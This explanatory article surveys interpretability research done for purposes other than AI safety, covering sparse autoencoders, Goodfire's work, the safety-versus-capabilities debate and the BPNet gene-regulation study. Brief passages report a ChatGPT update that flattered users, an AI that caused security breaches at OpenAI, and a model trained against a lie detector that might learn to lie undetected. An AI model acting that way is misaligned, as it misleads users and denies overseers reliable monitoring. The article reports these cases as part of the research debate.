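# Interpretability research for purposes other than AI safety

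## What interpretability research is and how its main tools work

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model produces its outputs, either from what happens inside the model or from which parts of the input the output depends on. It is needed because, unlike programmers who write the rules of ordinary software, developers of an AI model write only a training procedure. In almost all cases, they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Much of the research aims to make AI safer, but scientists also use it to try to learn about DNA, proteins, disease or mathematics from models that predict them well. They then have to decide when a fact about the model is also true of the world.

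### Weights and activations

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The input arrives as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the data. Activations are the numbers computed inside the network for a particular input, so they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. A neuron is a single position in a layer.

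Anyone who has a model can read every weight in it, but the weights alone explain very little. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with school grades in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. A straight-line model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is the pupil's Portuguese grade minus the average. The model predicts 10.46 for a pupil who is average in Portuguese, and each additional mark in Portuguese raises the prediction by 0.77. A three-layer neural network given more facts about each pupil cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted individually in this way. A large weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

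Early researchers tried reading single neurons, but found that some respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a well-known image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such neurons that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here means a pattern in the activations that may stand for one recognisable thing. Superposition is possible if the network spreads each feature over many neurons and only a few features are active at a time.

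### Probes, attribution, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether particular information can be read from a model's activations. Researchers collect labelled inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. If it succeeds on new inputs, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A probe can also detect only the information that researchers chose to label.

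Attribution gives each input or feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. One family of methods computes a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the input changed very slightly. Another alters the inputs and records how the output changes. The gradient is a straight-line approximation, and sometimes a poor one. The same review cites tests in which some gradient methods gave scores that did not depend on the model.

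Ablation removes or alters part of a model to see what changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one open language model at every step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A more delicate version, called patching, swaps in activations from another input. Suppose a model is completing "the capital of France is" and some of its activations are replaced with those recorded on "the capital of Italy is". If its answer shifts from "Paris" to "Rome", the swapped part carried information about the country. The swap shows nothing about information the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation can also put a network into states that did not occur in training, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the question being studied.

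In steering, researchers strengthen a feature and observe the output. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) recounts a familiar case in which Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a chatbot, and the bridge then appeared in all its responses.

### The sparse autoencoder

The tools so far work best for someone who already has a candidate in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces the candidates. It is a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In the notation of Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, an account by an interpretability company of its work on a DNA model, the steps are these:

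1. Take the list of activations x at one layer and encode it: f = σ(W_e x + b_e). The list f has one entry for each feature in the dictionary and is usually much longer than x.
2. The function σ keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero.
3. Decode: x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the few patterns that survived.
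4. Train all the weights and biases to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences, as small as possible.

Training uses no labels, and its only objective is to rebuild x from very few entries. Researchers hope the most efficient way to do this is to use recurring, meaningful patterns.

A toy example has three neurons, four features and k = 2. The biases are zero, and each row of W_e is half of the matching pattern in W_d. The activations x = (4, 0, 0) give the following values.

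| Feature | Pattern in W_d | Score before the cut | Entry of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (1, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (−1, 1, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| D | (−1, −1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

Decoding gives 2 × (1, 1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1, −1) = (4, 0, 0), so the error is zero. Someone looking at the neurons would see one active and guess that there was one cause, but the SAE's output has two active features, whose effects on the other two neurons cancel out. With x = (4, 0, 1), the scores for A and B become 2.5 and 1.5, the reconstruction is (4, 1, 1), and the error is 1. Training would adjust the weights to reduce the average error over millions of inputs.

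Older SAEs penalized the total size of f rather than fixing k. This penalty also shrank the entries worth keeping. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) argued for keeping the top k entries instead. Goodfire used a variant, BatchTopK, that applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so one position in a sequence can have more active features than another.

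Gao and colleagues trained such a dictionary, with 16 million features, on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and then ran GPT-4 with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the true activations. GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary evidently missed a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

SAEs have also done badly against simpler methods when the concept is known in advance. Across 113 classification tasks that Peng and colleagues review, a classifier trained on SAE features did no better than one trained on the raw activations. This is unsurprising, since a reconstruction cannot hold more information than the original. They argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for this job but are useful for listing concepts nobody had specified. That use matters to scientists hoping to find something new, although new concepts are harder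 to check because there is no known answer to compare them with.

A partial safeguard is to run the same analysis on an untrained model or on random sequence, which shows what appears when there is nothing to find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a related test in which parts of the SAE itself were frozen at random values. When a classifier could use five features, these partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. A good score on that kind of measure is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

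Some researchers now doubt that a dictionary is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output rather than what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition, including the cat-and-car neuron. All this evidence comes from language and image models, so it doesn't show how readable the neurons of a DNA model are.

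### The biology in brief

DNA is a long chain built from four chemical units, the bases A, C, G and T, and an organism's genome is its complete DNA. A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, and they fold into shapes that largely determine what they do. The cell reads the coding part of a gene three bases at a time, and each triplet stands for one amino acid or for "stop". Non-coding DNA is all the DNA that does not specify protein. Some of it controls when genes are active, and some yields useful RNA (a close chemical relative of DNA), but nobody has shown a function for a large part of the non-coding DNA in humans.

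Viruses that infect bacteria can insert their genome into the host's, and the inserted stretch is called a prophage. Many bacteria also carry CRISPR arrays, in which a short repeated sequence alternates with different short sequences called spacers. Bacteria typically acquire a spacer by copying a piece of DNA from an invading virus, and they later use the copy to recognise the same virus and cut its DNA. Biologists mark genes, prophages, CRISPR arrays and other features on published genomes, and these marks are called annotations.

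Models of DNA and protein learn from the sequences themselves, so their training needs no annotations. A DNA model such as Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, predicts the next base from those before it. Many protein models instead fill in amino acids hidden during training. Both are foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and others reuse for many tasks. When a feature in such a model matches genes or prophages, the match comes from regularities in the sequence.

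### Matching a feature to a label

To name a feature, researchers usually look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. People find such patterns too easily, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the method yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions in a network. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on *stop*" had received a high score, although it was far too broad.

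Precision and recall measure such errors. Suppose a prophage is 1,000 bases long, and a feature fires on 800 bases, 600 of them inside the prophage. Precision is the share of the bases it fires on that are in the prophage, 600/800 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the prophage's bases that it fires on, 600/1,000 = 0.60. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67, and is low whenever either is low. A feature that fired on the entire genome would have perfect recall but a very low F1. Goodfire matched features to known biological concepts with a variant of F1 called domain-F1.

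Biological annotations are incomplete, which makes the score harder to interpret. The 200 bases outside the prophage count as errors whether the feature is imprecise or the bases are viral DNA that no one has marked.

Unlike F1, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off between firing and not firing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC can make a detector of rare things look better than it is. For example, a detector might search 10,000 stretches of DNA, of which 100 are viral, and flag 90 of the viral ones and 5% of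 the rest. Its AUROC may well exceed 0.9, even though 495 of its 585 alarms are false.

### From the model to the world

Any scientific use of these tools has to meet two conditions. The explanation must be faithful to the model, meaning that the features or inputs it identifies are the ones that produce the output. The model must also have learned a pattern that holds in the world, rather than an accident of its training data.

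A probe that reads out information the model never uses fails the condition of faithfulness. Sharkey and colleagues mention a case that fails the other condition, in which image models recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. It fails because a map highlighting the fingers would be faithful to the model but would teach people nothing about fish.

Researchers usually check a model against the world by measuring its accuracy on data held back from training. The fish model could pass that check if the new photographs also had anglers in them. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even perfect accuracy and a perfectly faithful explanation would not show that a model works the same way as the thing it predicts. Accuracy only compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness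 only compares the explanation with the model. Two systems can reach the same answers by different methods. For example, a small network that learned clock arithmetic used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, where a person might simply carry digits.

Freiesleben and colleagues are more hopeful. They distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and show that well-chosen questions about the model as a whole can recover statistical relationships in the data, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Without further assumptions, these relationships show association but not causation. Their disagreement with Oh and Jin is smaller than it looks, because Oh and Jin direct their argument at claims about mechanism and accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions. On either view, a model supports claims about association much more readily than claims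 about causation.

Results from inside a model therefore differ in scientific value. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, separates confirming existing knowledge from discovering new knowledge and warns that the same workflow can generate false knowledge. Results can be divided further into rediscoveries, hypotheses and confirmed discoveries. A rediscovery is something scientists already knew and have now found in the model, such as a feature that fires on annotated prophages. It is good evidence that the method works but adds nothing to biology. A hypothesis is a new claim suggested by the model's internals. For example, if the same feature fires on an unannotated stretch of DNA, that stretch may be viral too. A hypothesis becomes a confirmed discovery when an experiment, independent data or a proof supports it, for instance when the stretch turns out to match the genome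 of a virus that was not used to train the model or choose the feature. Further ablations cannot replace this evidence, because they test how the model works rather than whether the bacterium's DNA is viral.

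## The reasons given for interpretability besides safety

Scientific discovery is only one reason people give for studying the inside of AI models. Some companies want to explain a model's decisions to customers and regulators, or to fix faulty products. A few people hope to find out whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally, and many researchers are curious about how a trained network computes its answers. Often the same people also work on safety. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, include staff from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, as well as Jessica Rumbelow of the startup Leap Laboratories.

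### Microscope AI and scientific knowledge

The best-known version of the scientific motive is microscope AI, an idea of Chris Olah's. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Hubinger wrote the account after long exchanges with Olah, but presented it as an interpretation of Olah's views.

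With microscope AI, researchers would train a model to predict a dataset, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves instead of having the model act. Olah contrasts this with Google Translate, which people use for its output. A microscope version would let a linguist study what the translation model had learned about languages.

Olah offered this partly as a safety measure. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts in the world to reach goals, can do damage that a model under inspection cannot, and Olah thought safety researchers had accepted too readily that someone had to build agents. An earlier, purely scientific version of the idea appears in an essay that Hubinger quotes, where Olah compared a neural network to a telescope, whose user learns about the stars as well as about telescopes. That passage is about understanding data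 and doesn't mention agents, so even this idea doesn't belong clearly to safety or to science.

Hubinger reports that Olah thought agents would be more competitive than microscopes, and ranked microscopes last among four ways interpretability could help safety. Olah put more hope in checking a model for problems before its release. Microscopes might still be enough for some time if interpretability tools became very good and the leading group of AI developers was far ahead of the next.

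Olah also expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, because stronger models would form cleaner concepts, but only up to about human level. Beyond that, the concepts would stay clean but become alien to people. This would complicate the scientific use of interpretability, because scientists gain most from a model that has found something no human knows, and Olah expected the concepts in such a model to be the hardest to recognise.

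Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the scientific case again in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He observed that AI had become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often cannot understand the patterns it predicts and so gain no biological insight from them. Goodfire, a company that works on this problem, lists "model-to-human knowledge transfer" as one of its two main uses for interpretability in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026). Its examples are its work with the Arc Institute, which developed the biological model Evo 2, and its search for signs of Alzheimer's disease in another biological model.

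People who think this is feasible often compare neural networks with living things. Potts (2025) argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people designed neural networks, so understanding them should be much easier than understanding biology, and that difficulty doesn't deter biologists. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers have perfect access to a network and can run as many experiments on it as their computers allow. That access should help them explain a model, but it cannot show whether the model's concepts match nature.

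### Explaining decisions

One reason for interpretability is legal. According to Amodei, the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using models that nobody can see inside. Amodei adds that even without such laws, companies avoid using opaque models where a few mistakes could do serious damage, because they cannot fully set limits on how the models will behave. Goodfire similarly wants tools that trace how a model reached a particular answer in medical diagnosis and financial decisions.

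Amodei names no statute. A lender who must give reasons could instead use a simple model, such as a linear model like the one that predicted school grades, whose weights anyone can read. Interpretability is therefore worthwhile here only if an opaque model judges borrowers much better than a simple one. The explanation would also have to be faithful to the model. If a model turned someone down because of their postcode, a plausible explanation that mentioned only their income would mislead them and might hide discrimination.

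Amodei also saw a commercial advantage in interpretability. Anthropic planned to sell it to industries that especially value explanations for decisions, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability themselves. Most of his essay is about the dangers of powerful AI, so he was using the threat of competition to encourage more safety research.

### Repairing and improving products

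Developers also want to know why a product goes wrong. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. Goodfire points out that OpenAI's testers felt that something was "off" before the release but could not trace the feeling to a cause. It believes better tools might have let them follow up the suspicion in time.

Potts draws a less favourable lesson from the same episode. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a feature or any other internal mechanism. Goodfire's account is compatible with this, since it describes what interpretability could have done. In August 2025, Potts still could not point to a success story in safety, and advised the field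 to "diversify away from AI safety" and produce more cases where interpretability improves models.

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of personal data that Goodfire built for Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm, and that is now in use. Rakuten's customers send messages to an AI agent in English and Japanese, and the company wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before processing the messages further. The detector had to miss very little and be cheap enough to run on every message. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train it only on invented messages.

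The detector works in these steps:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the message alongside the main model that answers the user.
2. An SAE with 32,768 features rewrites the small model's activations at a middle layer.
3. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a classifier uses the active features to predict whether it belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

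When Goodfire asked the small model to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51%. The classifier reading the same model's features scored 96%. Prompted large language models could match that score, but they cost 10 to 500 times as much to run. Features also worked better than raw activations when Goodfire moved from invented messages to real ones. This result differs from most earlier comparisons, including the 113 classification tasks on which SAE features brought no advantage. Goodfire suggests that the difference may be due to the shift from invented to real data, the Japanese text, and the use of a smaller dictionary.

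Finding personal data did not require looking inside a model, however. Goodfire also trained an even smaller language model, DeBERTa, to find it directly. DeBERTa matched the SAE detector when a prediction had to mark exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that a company already running the SAE detector can add other detectors to the small model it runs on at almost no extra cost, and can inspect the features to check that a detector isn't relying on a coincidence in the training data. The saving is plausible for a firm that needs dozens of detectors, but Rakuten's case shows the benefit for only one.

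### Model welfare and curiosity

Amodei also briefly mentions that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient, or may one day be, and whether they deserve rights. There is some reason to look inside the system for an answer, because a chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of text by people describing their feelings and could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

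But interpretability tools are not yet suited to testing whether a model is sentient. A probe for sentience would need labelled examples of sentient and non-sentient models, which nobody has. Researchers could find a feature that activates on text about pain, but it might represent pain only as a topic, as another feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability could provide evidence only after someone had a theory of which internal processes matter for sentience, and Amodei does not propose one.

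Curiosity is another reason. Goodfire lists "a deep curiosity about how neural networks work" among its reasons for basic research, and Potts praises a field in which the thrill of discovery often overtakes practical uses. Sharkey and colleagues hope interpretability will help explain the nature of intelligence. The findings that attract such people are often small and exact. Olah's team found that image networks often detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately and then combine the results. Other researchers found that language models arrange numbers along a helix, like a coiled spring, and add them by rotation.

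Some interpretability research may be useful to other sciences. Potts sees opportunities in linguistics and cognitive science. Amodei urges neuroscientists to join the field because they can collect data from artificial networks far more easily than from brains, and can then apply some of the conclusions to brains. Olah had also wanted to recruit neuroscientists, along with systems biologists, but for the benefit of interpretability, because they already knew how to study circuits they had not designed.

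### Whether these uses work against safety

Some people in the safety community regard the other motives as a danger. One of them, who writes as plex, compared interpretability research to the space race in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, so scientists could build missile technology while believing they were working on a great scientific endeavour. Plex thinks interpretability researchers may be in a similar position. They believe they are making AI safe, but AI companies can use their tools to find inefficiencies in models and build stronger ones sooner. Salaries and prestige encourage researchers to stay, and plex advises them to ask who will cite their work.

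The analogy describes how people could deceive themselves, but plex gives little evidence of how often they do. The main example is Hyena, a language model design that its developers guided with interpretability benchmarks. In a later review, plex stood by the claim but acknowledged other explanations for the field's popularity, such as that it prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs and that AI companies find the work easy to evaluate.

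Someone who openly studies DNA models for the sake of biology is still unavailable for safety work, even though they are not deceived in this way. This could matter because the field is so small. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time.

Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, argue more directly that the better people understand a model, the more easily they can improve its capabilities, and that more powerful AI brings greater risk. They worry most about tools that would help an AI system understand and improve itself. They advise researchers to choose safer topics and, in some cases, to share results only with selected people.

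They are much less worried about work on a single model with no wider application, such as the network that learned clock arithmetic. Most studies of DNA or protein models seem to fall into this group, because learning how a network recognises a gene gives chatbot developers little to copy. The methods do carry over, though. Goodfire values scientific models partly as a place to test new interpretability methods, since researchers can check the results against measurements of the physical world.

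#### The replies

Olah accepted in 2019 that interpretability would probably speed up capabilities, but expected the benefits to be larger. As Hubinger explains it, the outcome depends on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search can. If they can, AI will advance faster, but developers will also get used to understanding what they build, which should make it safer. If they cannot, interpretability will not speed anything up but will still be useful for finding problems. This argument assumes that understanding spreads along with the performance gains, but a company could adopt a better design that came out of interpretability research without learning anything more about its own models.

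Another worry is that if careful researchers leave, commercial ones will do the same work less cautiously. Mckernon and Shovelain raise this objection to their own advice but doubt that it matters much, because they suspect that commercially minded researchers already vastly outnumber safety-minded ones.

Potts rejects the claim that interpretability has added almost nothing to capabilities, which would also answer the critics if true. The claim usually comes from people who think the field is useless. One of Potts's examples is the induction head, a mechanism inside language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. Its discovery led to better state space models, which are alternatives to the usual design of language models. Mckernon and Shovelain report that two papers on improving AI cited the discovery as a core motivation, and that the papers'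 writers confirmed this. Potts also credits interpretability with improvements to image classifiers and to the steering of language models. Potts offers these advances as proof of the field's worth, but plex would count them as harm.

Both sides, however, count too much as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis of how networks behave, which would make interpretability part of almost every advance in AI. Mckernon and Shovelain include DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which worked out how model size should grow with the available computing power but did not try to explain any model's outputs. Without such cases, the record up to 2025 is a modest number of real improvements.

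In 2026 Goodfire provided a clearer example by using interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements. The claim that interpretability does nothing for capabilities is therefore wrong. The weaker claim that it has contributed little to the most powerful models fits the public evidence, although AI companies have no reason to publish a technique that gives them an advantage.

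#### Training on what the tools find

Goodfire's hallucination result is part of a programme the company calls intentional design, in which developers use a model's internals to decide what the model should learn. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, compared ordinary training to an "astronomically expensive lottery ticket", because developers find out what they have made only afterwards. Some safety researchers object that using interpretability tools in training could make the tools less reliable. If a developer trains a model until a lie detector reading its activations stops firing, the model may have stopped lying, or it may now lie in a way the detector misses. These researchers would rather keep interpretability out of training so that it remains an independent check.

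*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends the research, though not necessarily its use in the most advanced models, on the grounds that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour and nobody yet knows whether internals make a worse stand-in than outputs do. The effect of training on internals may also depend on details, such as whether the developer keeps one fixed detector or retrains it as the model changes. The post also predicts that AI companies won't adopt these methods soon because their training systems would be painful to change. This prediction offers only weak reassurance, since one reader replied that the changes would take a few days at most.

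### Goodfire and OpenAI

The same discussion turned to whether AI companies would pay for any of this. Goodfire, a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated public purpose), raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. One critic saw no source of profits on that scale other than helping to train the most advanced models. Another participant doubted that a leading AI company would pay more than about $25 million for research it could redo itself.

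By November 2026 OpenAI had considered buying all of Goodfire for $5 billion or more, at least four times the startup's February valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was especially interested in the work of Cammarata, who is now at Goodfire and argues that individual neurons are already readable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned the purchase down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired.

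On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would study OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. They will report mainly to OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

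There is clearly commercial demand for interpretability, but in this case the demand arose from safety failures. OpenAI expects its researchers to use the findings to make its models safer. The method could also serve other purposes, since an analysis that shows why a training run produced bad behaviour may also show why it wasted computing power.

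## Reading the rules of gene control from a DNA model

Nerve cells and liver cells carry the same genome but use different genes. Much of the difference comes from transcription factors, proteins that attach to short DNA patterns, called motifs, and help turn genes on or off. Motifs are so short that copies occur by chance all over the genome, and a transcription factor binds only some of them. Which copies it binds depends partly on the other motifs nearby, and perhaps on their order and spacing, which biologists call motif syntax.

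By 2021 the evidence about syntax was mixed. When researchers mutated or redesigned enhancers, the stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity, the arrangement of motifs often mattered, but searches of whole genomes rarely found any arrangement more often than expected by chance. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021), Avsec, Weilert and colleagues trained a neural network called BPNet to predict where transcription factors bind, and then worked out which patterns its predictions depended on.

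### What BPNet predicted

The team studied four transcription factors, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, in mouse embryonic stem cells. They located each one with ChIP-nexus, a technique that fixes proteins to the DNA, pulls out the fragments carrying one factor, and uses an enzyme to digest each strand from its end until the protein blocks the enzyme. The stopping points show the factor's position almost to the base, much more precisely than the older ChIP-seq method does.

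These experiments yielded 147,974 bound regions, each 1,000 bases long. BPNet takes each region's DNA sequence and predicts the total number of stopping points and how they are distributed along each strand. Its first layer scans for patterns up to 25 bases long, and nine more layers combine them over longer distances.

On chromosomes held back from training, BPNet's predicted binding positions matched the experiment about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. BPNet was worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats of the experiment. The team suspected that totals also depend on more distant DNA and on how tightly the cell packs the region. BPNet therefore learned mostly about where in a region a factor binds, and less about how much of it binds there.

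### From scores to motifs

The researchers extracted motifs from the trained network in four steps:

1. An attribution method called DeepLIFT scores each base. It compares the prediction for the real sequence, f(x), with the prediction for a neutral reference, f(r), and works back through the layers to divide the difference among the bases, so that f(x) − f(r) = Σcᵢ. BPNet predicts a whole profile, so the team gave more weight to positions where it predicted more binding.
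2. A program called TF-MoDISco picks out short stretches with high scores. The threshold comes from scores on shuffled DNA, which serves as a random control.
3. TF-MoDISco aligns similar stretches, groups them and averages their scores. Each group becomes one motif.
4. The team scans all the regions for places that match a motif and also have high scores.

This produced 51 motifs. Eighteen were unusually long and came mostly from retrotransposons, virus-like elements that have copied themselves around the genome. Many of the other 33 were near-duplicates, and the researchers selected 11 by hand. They mapped these to 241,005 places.

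Some of the motifs were already known. In the joint motif for Oct4 and Sox2, for example, the highest-scoring bases are those the proteins touch in a known crystal structure. Two other motifs belonged to Zic3 and Esrrb, transcription factors that the team had not measured. New ChIP-nexus experiments found both proteins at the mapped sites, although the Esrrb signal was more diffuse.

In the retrotransposons, the scores picked out only the short parts that predicted binding. Counting common sequences picks out the whole element instead, because copies of a retrotransposon are nearly identical.

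### The spacing rule

To find out how motifs affect one another, the team used BPNet as a substitute for the laboratory. They placed motif A in 128 random sequences and recorded the average height of its predicted binding peak, h_A. They then added motif B at a distance of d bases and measured the height at the same spot again, h_AB. Motif B can add some signal there by itself, so they corrected for it:

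effect of B on A = (h_AB − (h_B − h_0)) / h_A

Here h_B is the height with only B present, and h_0 is the height with neither. If h_A is 10, h_AB is 18, h_B is 3 and h_0 is 1, the result is 1.6, so B raises binding at A by 60%.

Nanog's predicted binding was stronger when another Nanog motif or a Sox2 motif was nearby, especially within 35 bases. The effect rose and fell with distance, and the base scores around Nanog motifs repeated about every 10.5 bases, roughly one full turn of the DNA helix. A second motif therefore helps most when it lies on the same side of the DNA. The team called this soft syntax because binding varies with the distance between motifs rather than requiring one exact spacing. A Sox2 motif helped Nanog bind, but a Nanog motif did not help Sox2 bind.

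The same 10.5-base rhythm appeared in five models trained on different parts of the data. It also appeared in the measurements, where Nanog bound more strongly at pairs of motifs with the preferred spacing. BPNet was trained on those measurements, so they are not independent evidence, but the rhythm also appeared in a model trained on separate ChIP-seq data. Traditional motif searches had missed it. Avsec and colleagues could not tell whether the rhythm arises because Nanog touches neighbouring proteins or because it binds the exposed side of DNA that is wrapped around other proteins.

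### The genome-editing test

The team then edited living cells with CRISPR/Cas9. They chose one region of mouse chromosome 10 with a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif about 120 bases apart. In some cells they changed two bases of the Sox2 motif, and in others two bases of the Nanog motif. They grew three independent cell lines for each edit and measured binding again.

| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
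|---|---|---|
| Sox2 (TTG to AGG) | Lost at the edited motif | Almost gone near the edit and lower at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog (TGA to GGC) | No noticeable change | Lost at the edited motif and lower nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. They confirm, at one site, that Nanog binding depends on the Sox2 motif and not the other way round. The 10.5-base spacing rule is still a well-supported hypothesis, because the researchers did not test it directly by moving either motif. A direct test would shift one of two neighbouring motifs by about five bases, half a turn of the helix, and check whether Nanog binding fell.

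### What interpretation added to prediction

BPNet could have predicted the effects of these edits without interpretation, but the team would not have known from a list of predictions which edits were worth making. A 1,000-base region has 3,000 possible single-base changes. Interpretation reduced the predictions to a few general claims about motifs, distance and direction, and the team could then choose an experiment to test one of them.

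Access to the network's internals was less essential here, and its main benefit was speed. DeepLIFT needs access to the layers, but the spacing experiment used only inputs and outputs, so anyone who knew the motifs could have run it without seeing inside the model. The team even chose DeepLIFT's reference, an input of all zeros, because the resulting scores best matched those from mutating bases and rerunning the model.

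The extracted motifs also left out part of what BPNet had learned. When Avsec and colleagues predicted how the DNA would change in cells deprived of Oct4 or Sox2, a simple model using the network's last internal layer did better than one using the list of motifs.

Biologists now use the method routinely. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a reference database of motifs, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors. Its curators obtained these motifs with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco, and checked them against evidence obtained outside living cells.

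### PISA and the enzyme's fingerprint

BPNet's scores can hide a motif's effects because they give each base a single number for its effect on the whole profile. For example, if a motif lowers the signal by 4 at its own position and raises it by 2 on each side, its total is zero and it seems to do nothing.

Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory at the Stowers Institute, which helped develop BPNet, has addressed this with PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). The method, described by McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, applies attribution to each output position separately. This gives a table whose entry P(i→j) is the influence of input base i on the prediction at position j. In the example above, the table would show −4 in the middle and +2 on each side.

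The team found a real case of this in fruit flies. A repeated CA sequence creates a dip in DNA accessibility about 50 bases wide, with slightly higher accessibility on both sides. The ordinary score at one such site was close to zero. When the researchers replaced 712 of these repeats with random bases in the model's input, the dip flattened but the total signal barely changed.

PISA also showed that the model had learned a bias in the laboratory method. The team was studying nucleosomes in yeast, which are protein spools with about 150 bases of DNA wrapped around each one. Researchers map nucleosomes with an enzyme called MNase, which digests the DNA between them. MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others, especially those rich in A and T, so where the surviving fragments end depends on the enzyme as well as the nucleosomes. This bias appeared in the PISA table as a strong diagonal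 band, because the bases around a cut mostly affect the signal at the cut itself.

#### Changing what the model learns

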